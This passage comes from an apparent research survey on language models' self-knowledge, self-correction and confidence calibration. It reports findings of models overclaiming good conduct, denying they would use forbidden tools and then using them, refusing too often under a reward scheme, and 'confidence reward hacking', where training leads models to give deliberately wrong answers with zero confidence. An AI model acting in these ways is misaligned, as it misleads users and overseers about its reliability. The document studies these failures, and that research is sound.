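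These simple formulas predicted 80.4% of choices, so the models were choosing quite systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. True agreement is probably higher, because in the fifth of cases where the formula predicted the wrong option, the attribute it identified as the main driver favoured the option the model had rejected, so a match was very unlikely. If all the matches came from the other cases, agreement there was about 76%. In many of the remaining mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally, as in the drug example, where a model that named durability would be nearly right. When contributions were this close, models disagreed with the formula's driver for their actual choice 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

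Some mismatches were real errors about what had influenced the choice. In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the factor the formula identified as the driver, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the formula's factor changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often cite plausible reasons instead of the actual influences. The models' reasons were at least relevant, because models almost never named the symmetry of the packaging when the researchers substituted it for durability.

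### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some stated preferences predict behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised users on where to donate. The ranking from each model's advice almost matched its stated ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), although nobody had asked them to act on their preferences.

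The link was much weaker when the behaviour was how well a model did a task. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

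Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly. They measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries, which were consistent enough to predict 94% of new choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for a preferred outcome beat those written for a less preferred one only 51.2% of the time. The models could write better, since texts written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

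Chiu and colleagues also found values that predict behaviour, but they inferred them from models' choices in dilemmas rather than from what the models said they valued. Across 28 models, those that favoured privacy in the dilemmas tended to do better on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests (a correlation of 0.51), and those that favoured care tended to do worse (−0.48). The dilemmas are hypothetical, and the one about medical trials ends by asking the model what it *would* do. So a model's answer about a detailed situation may predict its behaviour even when its answer about abstract values does not.

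The positive and negative results are compatible if a preference can influence an answer without the model knowing much about itself. A model that says it prefers one charity and then recommends it is making nearly the same judgment twice. But to predict how often it will give in to users across a whole subject, the model has to describe a pattern in its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar link this to a principle from research on human attitudes, that attitudes predict behaviour best when both concern the same specific thing.

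One of their side experiments also supports this explanation. They asked models to predict how other named models would do on individual knowledge questions. The predictions matched the predicting model's own results (+0.28) more closely than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question apparently led the model to draw on its own tendencies, even when predicting another model's answer. The evidence is tentative because it comes from development data, and a related sign of self-knowledge in that data disappeared in the final test.

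The donation study also lacks the comparison with other models that Blandfort and Pawar insist on. If all five models prefer the same recipients, one model's stated preferences would predict another's advice as well as its own. Researchers could check this by swapping the rankings between models. If each ranking predicted its own model's advice best, the preferences would be specific to the model, though the model might still be repeating a judgment rather than observing anything about itself.

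### When a gap is overclaiming

Many gaps between a model's stated and revealed values are not overclaiming, because the model has made no false claim about itself or its error is not in its own favour. "Language models should avoid stereotypes" is a standard, so a model that states it and then assumes a nurse is a woman has broken the standard but has not made a false report about itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks privacy 14th when stating its values but first in its choices, so its self-description is inaccurate without being flattering.

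A gap between the social values a model expresses and how it acts can be closer to overclaiming. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences that models expressed in dedicated tasks with their choices in games that pit private gain against the common good. Without an assigned persona, models expressed more concern for others and the environment than they showed in the games, where they favoured their own payoff more strongly than those preferences predicted. The expressed preferences make the models look better than their choices in the games do, though choosing between options is less explicit than claiming "I am generous".

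Predictions of harmful conduct are the clearest cases, because the size and direction of their errors can be measured. Even here, a model may not mean its answer as a prediction. In a test of different wordings, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar read the zeros as statements of policy ("I would not") and the other answers as estimates of frequency. A person who sincerely intends never to lie may also say "never" and be wrong. But the question asked for a number out of 100, and a user would rely on the answer as a forecast. An answer of zero is therefore an overclaim if the measured rate is well above zero, whatever the model meant by it.

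A flat denial can also be true. In the test of forbidden tools, every model predicted that it would never use one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on were right in the held-out scenarios. The correlations don't reflect this accuracy, because a rate that is always zero has no variation to predict. Other models made the same denial and then used the tools, so only measuring behaviour could distinguish the true denials from the false ones.

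## Does rereading its own answer make a model less overconfident?

The simplest way to correct an overconfident claim would be to have the model reread its answer. This takes one extra prompt and no tools or human feedback. But rereading can also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or make it more confident in an answer that was already wrong.

### Answer, critique, revise

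Intrinsic self-correction usually takes three steps. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems when prompted, and then answers again with its critique in context. Some researchers merge the last two steps. Either way, the model keeps a right answer, changes a right answer to a wrong one, corrects a wrong answer, or fails to correct it.

Only spoiling and fixing change the accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change as

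change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × fix rate − *a* × spoil rate

where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the spoil rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 70% accuracy gains 2.5 points. One that starts at 90% loses 2.5 points, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

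Revising its answers made Phi-4-reasoning-plus slightly less accurate in Zhang's tests. The model first solved 1,220 of 1,319 school maths problems. Revision then fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of the right ones. The model was about eleven times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but it had about twelve times as many right answers as wrong ones to begin with.

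### The negative result of 2023

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The earlier experimenters had stopped the revision as soon as an answer matched the key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would produce most of that rise. Each question has five options, so a model that learned its answer was wrong and picked an untried option at random, up to twice, would reach about 88%.

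When the models revised their answers twice without the answer key, accuracy fell for every model on every test. GPT-3.5 dropped to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. On school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% and Llama-2 from 62% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The request for a review may also have misled the models, since it implies that something is wrong, and a multiple-choice question always has another plausible option.

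Huang and colleagues also questioned two other apparent gains. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's maths answers for two rounds scored 83.0% using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the revision prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

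### Which tasks benefit

Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them without an answer key. The table shows what happened to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, as percentages of all questions.

| | Right kept | Right spoiled | Wrong fixed | Wrong kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 75.6 | 0 | 17.9 | 6.4 |
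| Hard reasoning problems (BBEH, multiple choice) | 21.75 | 13.25 | 12.75 | 52.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 78.0 |

The goal in the SAT puzzles is to find a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. This can be very hard, but checking a proposed answer is straightforward, so a model rereading its answer can test it against each condition. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the answers on these puzzles from right to wrong.

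Haiku's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 11% to 13.5% when it revised its answers, but the second pass was not much better than a fresh guess. The revised answer was right only 23% of the time when the first had been right, and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers to each kind of BBEH problem can be checked. Kinds rated easier to check tended to have a larger average gain from revision (a correlation of 0.65). Recommending films, which offers little to check, was among the tasks that gained nothing or got worse. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, had less room to improve and went from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended BBEH problems.

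Zhang's larger survey covers 29 models with publicly available weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. One of the largest gains is hard to attribute to self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths problems, even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. Its starting score was very low. Another small model, Command R7B, scored 88% on the same set of problems in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Llama may have had no real chance to work through the problems until the second pass.

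### When to accept a revision

Zhang trained classifiers to select which answers a model should revise, using only features of the first answer, such as signs of the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about correlation and causation, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while following the classifier left it at 56.1%.

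The wording of the review prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ, and all of them lowered average accuracy, though the neutral prompt lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers caused more right answers to become wrong than wrong answers to become right.

Zhang describes the results with classifiers as exploratory. They suggest that whether to trust a revision depends on the model, task and prompt. To find out, somebody has to test that combination on questions with known answers, which is an external check.

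### What a passed check is worth

A model can also use rereading to judge an answer without changing it. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its check passes 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and 665 of those pass. Another 300 are wrong, and 240 of those pass. The probability that an answer is right, given that it passed, is

665 / (665 + 240) = 73%

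After the model checks its work, the user should be only 3 percentage points more confident in it. If the check passed just 20% of wrong answers, 60 errors would pass, and 665 of the 725 answers that passed would be correct, or 92%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass)

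The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The table gives its value for three checks, all of which pass 95% of right answers.

| Wrong answers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 73% | 37% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 92% | 13% |

The first check passes wrong answers as readily as right ones, so passing it is no evidence that an answer is right. Repeating the check does not help, because each further pass leaves the odds unchanged. Zhang found a real example in OLMo-3-7B, which had to decide whether to keep or change its answers to school maths problems. It called for no changes to the 1,301 answers that the software could read, though only 533 of them were right.

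Repeating the second check could help if each attempt were independent. An answer that passed five times in a row would then have an 85% chance of being right. But the same model is likely to miss the same error each time. If exactly the same wrong answers pass on every reading, the chance is still 73% after a hundred readings.

Now suppose the model is already overconfident: it is right 70% of the time but starts out 90% confident in every answer. If it knows how reliable its check is and updates correctly, the weak check (80%) lowers its average confidence to 89%, and the strong check (20%) lowers it to 81%. Even the strong check removes only about half of the overconfidence. A model that overrates its answers may well also overrate its ability to check them. If it has the weak check but believes it has the strong one, its average confidence rises to 92%.

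### Better answers, worse confidence

Most studies of self-correction measure whether answers improve, not whether confidence becomes more accurate. If revision raises accuracy from 70% to 75% and stated confidence from 90% to 97%, overconfidence grows from 20 to 22 percentage points. A check can also make confidence more accurate without changing any answers, if the model becomes less sure of the answers that fail. The gains on SAT puzzles would reduce overconfidence if stated confidence stayed the same, but Stav and colleagues did not measure confidence.

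Evidence on whether reviewing an answer reduces overconfidence is less encouraging. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, for example, copies of a model reviewed its finished software repairs and were still highly overconfident.

### Errors in a model's own words

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example the planted text states that 1 + 1 is 3. When the user appears to have written it, the model objects and gives the right answer. When the model appears to have written it, the model simply ends its turn. Tsui measures the difference as

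blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show mistakes being corrected. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97% on school maths. After training on 5,306 examples rich in corrections, it reached the right answer for 55.6% of the errors attributed to the user and 36.3% of those attributed to itself, which reduced its blind spot to 35%. Reasoning models, which see many such corrections in training, had little or no blind spot.

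Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This shows that the models could often find the right answer, but not that "Wait" is a good check. Every item in the test contains an error, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything would also score well. The practical value of "Wait" depends on how often it leads models to change right answers to wrong ones, which this test cannot measure.

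The size of the blind spot is also a poor guide to everyday errors. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had missed these errors in their own text but could have caught them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case changing the apparent author would not help.

But models do catch some errors in their answers. Silver and colleagues let models begin a maths solution, altered a detail in it, and let them continue. In one problem a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B detected the contradiction with the question and recalculated. Overall, it solved 43% of the school maths problems after such changes, compared with 96% without them, while the reasoning model R1 still solved 89%. A model partway through a solution may run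 into the contradiction as it works through the remaining steps. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Changing who said it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a claim's apparent source affects how often a model explicitly identifies it as wrong. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

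Llama 3.3 70B never did so when the maths error appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of cases when the claim also appeared as a memory entry. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. At least one outside label produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran controls with Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Wrapping the claim in markers with no stated source raised it from 16.7% to as much as 40%, and labelling it as a memory entry raised it to 70%, so both the visible boundary and the apparent source mattered. General warnings did much less, and telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

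The final answers barely changed. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so relabelling mainly made them report errors they could already work around. Reporting these errors still helps someone reading the reasoning, who would otherwise see a false claim go unchallenged. But the experimenters knew which claim was wrong and repeated only that one. They also picked tasks on which the models had failed to correct themselves, with only 30 tasks in most combinations, so the rates don't show how often relabelling would help in ordinary use.

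### Preferring its own work

A model can also overrate work that contains no single identifiable mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. The models still preferred their own output to better human work.

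This overplacement also limits self-correction, because a model that cannot recognise better work has little reason to change its draft. Removing the author's name might not be enough, since a model tends to write what it judges to be good and may judge the same text to be good again without knowing where it came from. Researchers could test this by swapping the names on the human's and the model's work. If the model then preferred the human's text, relabelling would help. If it still preferred the text it wrote, a second copy of the same model would be a poor judge too.

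### Confidence under challenge

Rereading might work better if someone else supplied the objections. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in three rounds. After each speech, the model that gave it privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%.

The models' average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence. Some models may have had good reason to expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence began at 50% and rose to 57.1%.

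When a model rated its chances, it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This might explain some of the initial confidence, but not the rise, because the imbalance mattered less as the debate went on. The task may also have encouraged confidence, since a model told to argue for one side may keep arguing for it when rating its chances. The models date from early 2025 or before.

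These results suggest that models can be too stubborn with an opponent, but in sycophancy tests they often abandon correct answers because a user disagrees. In both cases, their reaction may depend more on who is objecting than on whether the objection is sound.

### Moral self-correction

Some researchers use the same procedure to make a model's output less toxic or biased, with instructions such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased". In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated such instructions for up to ten rounds, mainly with a small model, Zephyr-7B. The results improved and then levelled off. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best score in the first round. Toxicity in free text took longer, about six rounds on average.

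The model's internal activity also settled into a pattern associated with non-toxic text. But when Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction in the second, fifth or eighth round, the activity immediately shifted towards the pattern associated with toxic text, however many moral instructions preceded it. The model seems to have followed the latest instruction, with no lasting change in its standards. The experiments measured only text and choices between written answers, so they do not show whether the model would behave better as an agent with tools and something to gain from misconduct.

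Liu and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty kept falling after its performance had stopped improving. They measured uncertainty by how much the model's answers varied in meaning or, for multiple-choice questions, by the probabilities of the options. Someone who estimated confidence from agreement among repeated answers would therefore see it rise in the later rounds, although the answers were no better.

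### Checks with tools or tests

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-correction with and without outside tools. The clearest comparison uses Reflexion, in which a model writes down lessons from failed attempts. Reflexion lowered average accuracy on school maths from 86.5% to 67.6% without tools, but raised it to 89.9% with them. On HotpotQA, which asks factual questions that require several pieces of information, accuracy fell by 11 points without tools and rose by 7 with them.

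Reflexion relies on outside feedback by design, so it was a poor candidate for working without tools. Self-Refine, in which the model relies on its own critique, reached 91.7% on the same maths problems, slightly better than Reflexion with tools. CRITIC, another method that uses tools, lowered accuracy on those problems by 9 points. Some reported gains also look inflated. On GPQA, the models began at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options, so part of the later improvement may come from fixing a poor first prompt. Reasoning models gained little from most methods, probably because they already check their work as they go.

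A model that knows its answer is wrong may still be unable to improve it, since knowing that an answer is wrong is different from knowing why. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models the correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Each model had to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then try again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by just 4.4 points on average, and longer hints tended to help less. Larger models may do better.

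For confidence, however, a test result is useful even if the model cannot repair the program, because the model can still report that the program failed. In the earlier calculation, a good test has a high likelihood ratio because a faulty program fails it whether or not the model believes the program works. This advantage shrinks if the model writes the tests itself, since it may build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests. A test also supports only the claim it checks. When the coding agent uploaded its work to the wrong place, the passing tests were evidence about the code but not about the upload, since they would have passed wherever the agent had uploaded it.

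## Can training make stated confidence match actual success?

A model judges its answer no better on a second reading than on the first. Training could improve that judgment, but the usual ways of training and testing models reward a confident guess more than an honest "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this rule a guess never has a lower expected score than "I don't know", because a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.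 The tenth gave some, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

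Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive when its grader checks only whether an answer is right. Pre-training doesn't, because it scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by assigning true probabilities. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model's token probabilities closely matched its success rate after pre-training but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

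### Charging for wrong answers

One remedy is to make errors cost something, as in the scoring scheme that Wang and colleagues used. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of *L*/(1 + *L*). To put this threshold at a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* equal to *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. With a 1-point penalty, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The penalty reverses the models' ranking, but both would have scored higher by declining every question.

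Kalai and colleagues propose writing the confidence threshold into the instructions of existing benchmarks. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, a model with the right level of caution for one penalty will be too cautious or too bold for another, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. A model that can adjust its caution to a stated threshold can do well under any penalty.

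Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train this adjustment directly in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths problems with a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. The penalty formula probably contributed, since the penalty reaches 99 points at a threshold of 99% and rises without limit as the threshold approaches 100%.

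Their second approach removes the random threshold. The model states a confidence *c* with its answer, and the reward assumes that it would answer at every threshold below *c* and decline at every threshold above. The reward is then an average over all thresholds. To keep the penalties finite, multiply the payoffs at each threshold by 1 − *t*, which doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile. A right answer now earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Adding these up over thresholds from 0 to *c*, and doubling the result for convenience, gives

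reward if right = 2*c* − *c*² = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

reward if wrong = −*c*²

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

### Correctness minus squared error

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed the same reward by a simpler route. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives the usual one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. A model that states 90% confidence gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 20% confidence, it gets 0.36 if it is right and −0.04 if it is wrong.

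If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *c* equals *p*, so reporting the true probability gives the model the highest expected reward for a given answer, *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets more reward for answers that are more likely to be right.

The point for correctness is essential. Without it, a truthful model would score −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest, at zero, when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Being certainly wrong is much easier. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated because the answers were always wrong.

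For their main experiments, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions and another on maths problems. They removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack information. The models gave their confidence after answering. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness.

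| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
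| Maths | Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one easy test, where it was right about 90% of the time, this high confidence made it look well calibrated. Training with RLCR produced a wide range of confidence levels that helped indicate whether an answer was right. The improvement was still large on unfamiliar kinds of questions, though a large error remained.

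The reward improved calibration more than reflection did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66) but did worse on the other question sets. It also requires running a second model.

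Later work found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths and found that RLCR lowered accuracy relative to ordinary training by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a version of Llama-8B. These results are consistent with the derivation, which identifies the best possible behaviour under the reward but cannot guarantee that training reaches it. The reward may also do too little to encourage improvement on hard questions. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of success, raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary training.

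Lee and Lee's own method asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any mismatch between the two confidence levels when the answer is right. This recovered more than half of Llama's lost accuracy. On questions unlike the training problems, the three models' ECE was 0.16 to 0.19, slightly better than with RLCR and far better than the 0.48 to 0.53 after ordinary training.

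### When wrong answers earn more

Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score adds ln *c* to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. With the point for correctness, a truthful model expects

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0 + ln 1 = 0. The model therefore scores higher by replacing its 20% answer with one that is certain to be wrong. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

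Giving the Brier score too much weight can cause the same problem. If its weight is doubled, a model that truthfully states its chance of success, *p*, earns an average reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a small game. A model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, it soon learned to name a nonexistent option with zero confidence in nearly every round, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. They did not see this collapse when they used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA.

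In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find what they call confidence reward hacking on real question sets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
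| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Both faulty rewards lowered accuracy, and the proportional loss was greatest on hard questions, where trying to answer increased the model's reward least. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. The faulty rewards drove accuracy almost to zero on a difficult set of maths problems but did much less harm on an easier set. Damani and colleagues may not have seen this effect because their model was larger and their HotpotQA test kept both relevant paragraphs in every question.

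Some users would prefer "Unknown" to an answer that is probably wrong, but others could use an answer marked "40% likely". A developer who picks the logarithmic score unintentionally sets a 65% threshold for answering. If a developer wants a model to decline below some confidence level, software can apply that threshold after the model honestly reports its confidence.

The logarithmic score can work if its weight is low enough. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight to about 0.19, which leaves an incentive to answer wrongly only when the chance of success is below about 0.5%, and accuracy stayed normal. They also built rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The models' errors generally shifted in the intended direction, so a developer can choose which error to risk. They also prove that every reward without an incentive to answer wrongly is a weighted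 average of Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalties, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and an equal or smaller one for a wrong answer.

### Learning when to delegate

In their study of Capability Self-Assessment, Yang and colleagues train models to make a decision instead of stating a number. Before attempting a problem, the model chooses whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The training labels record which problems each original model could solve, according to the five-attempt rules described earlier.

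They then compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for teaching the choice. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the model learned to output only the label. In two other forms, it learned to write a rationale before the label, using example rationales from either the model itself or a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own rationale and choice, and earned +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 otherwise.

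Training a model to judge its own ability can make it worse at the tasks themselves. Across six models, label-only tuning kept an average of 33.7% of the original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. Results ranged from 2.1% for OLMo2-7B in maths to 89.2% for Qwen3-8B. Perhaps some models learned to reply with a label instead of working through the problem. Tuning with rationales kept between 82.6% and 90.5% on average. After reinforcement learning, performance was 100.8% of the original in maths and 102.0% in science.

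Any such loss also makes the training labels out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve 80 of 100 problems before training. It learns to identify those 80 perfectly, but the training leaves it able to solve only 20 of them. Its choices all match the old labels, but it now attempts 60 problems that it will fail, so the training has made it badly overconfident. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, whose choices on science questions increasingly matched the old labels during label-only tuning while its ability declined.

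For this reason, they had each trained model attempt the test problems again and scored its choices against the new results. Their main measure, macro F1, has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to the two choices, so a model cannot score well by always picking the more common one. For Qwen3-4B on maths, macro F1 was 0.51 before training, 0.41 after label-only tuning and 0.80 after reinforcement learning. The supervised model mentioned earlier, which would have done better to attempt every problem, made the right choice 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the reinforcement-learning version.

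Qwen3-4B kept all its ability under supervised tuning when ordinary maths problems were mixed into the training, but its macro F1 was only 0.75, against 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same comparison. Protecting the model's ability therefore explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. For the largest model, Qwen3-14B, tuning with rationales gave better choices on science than reinforcement learning did.

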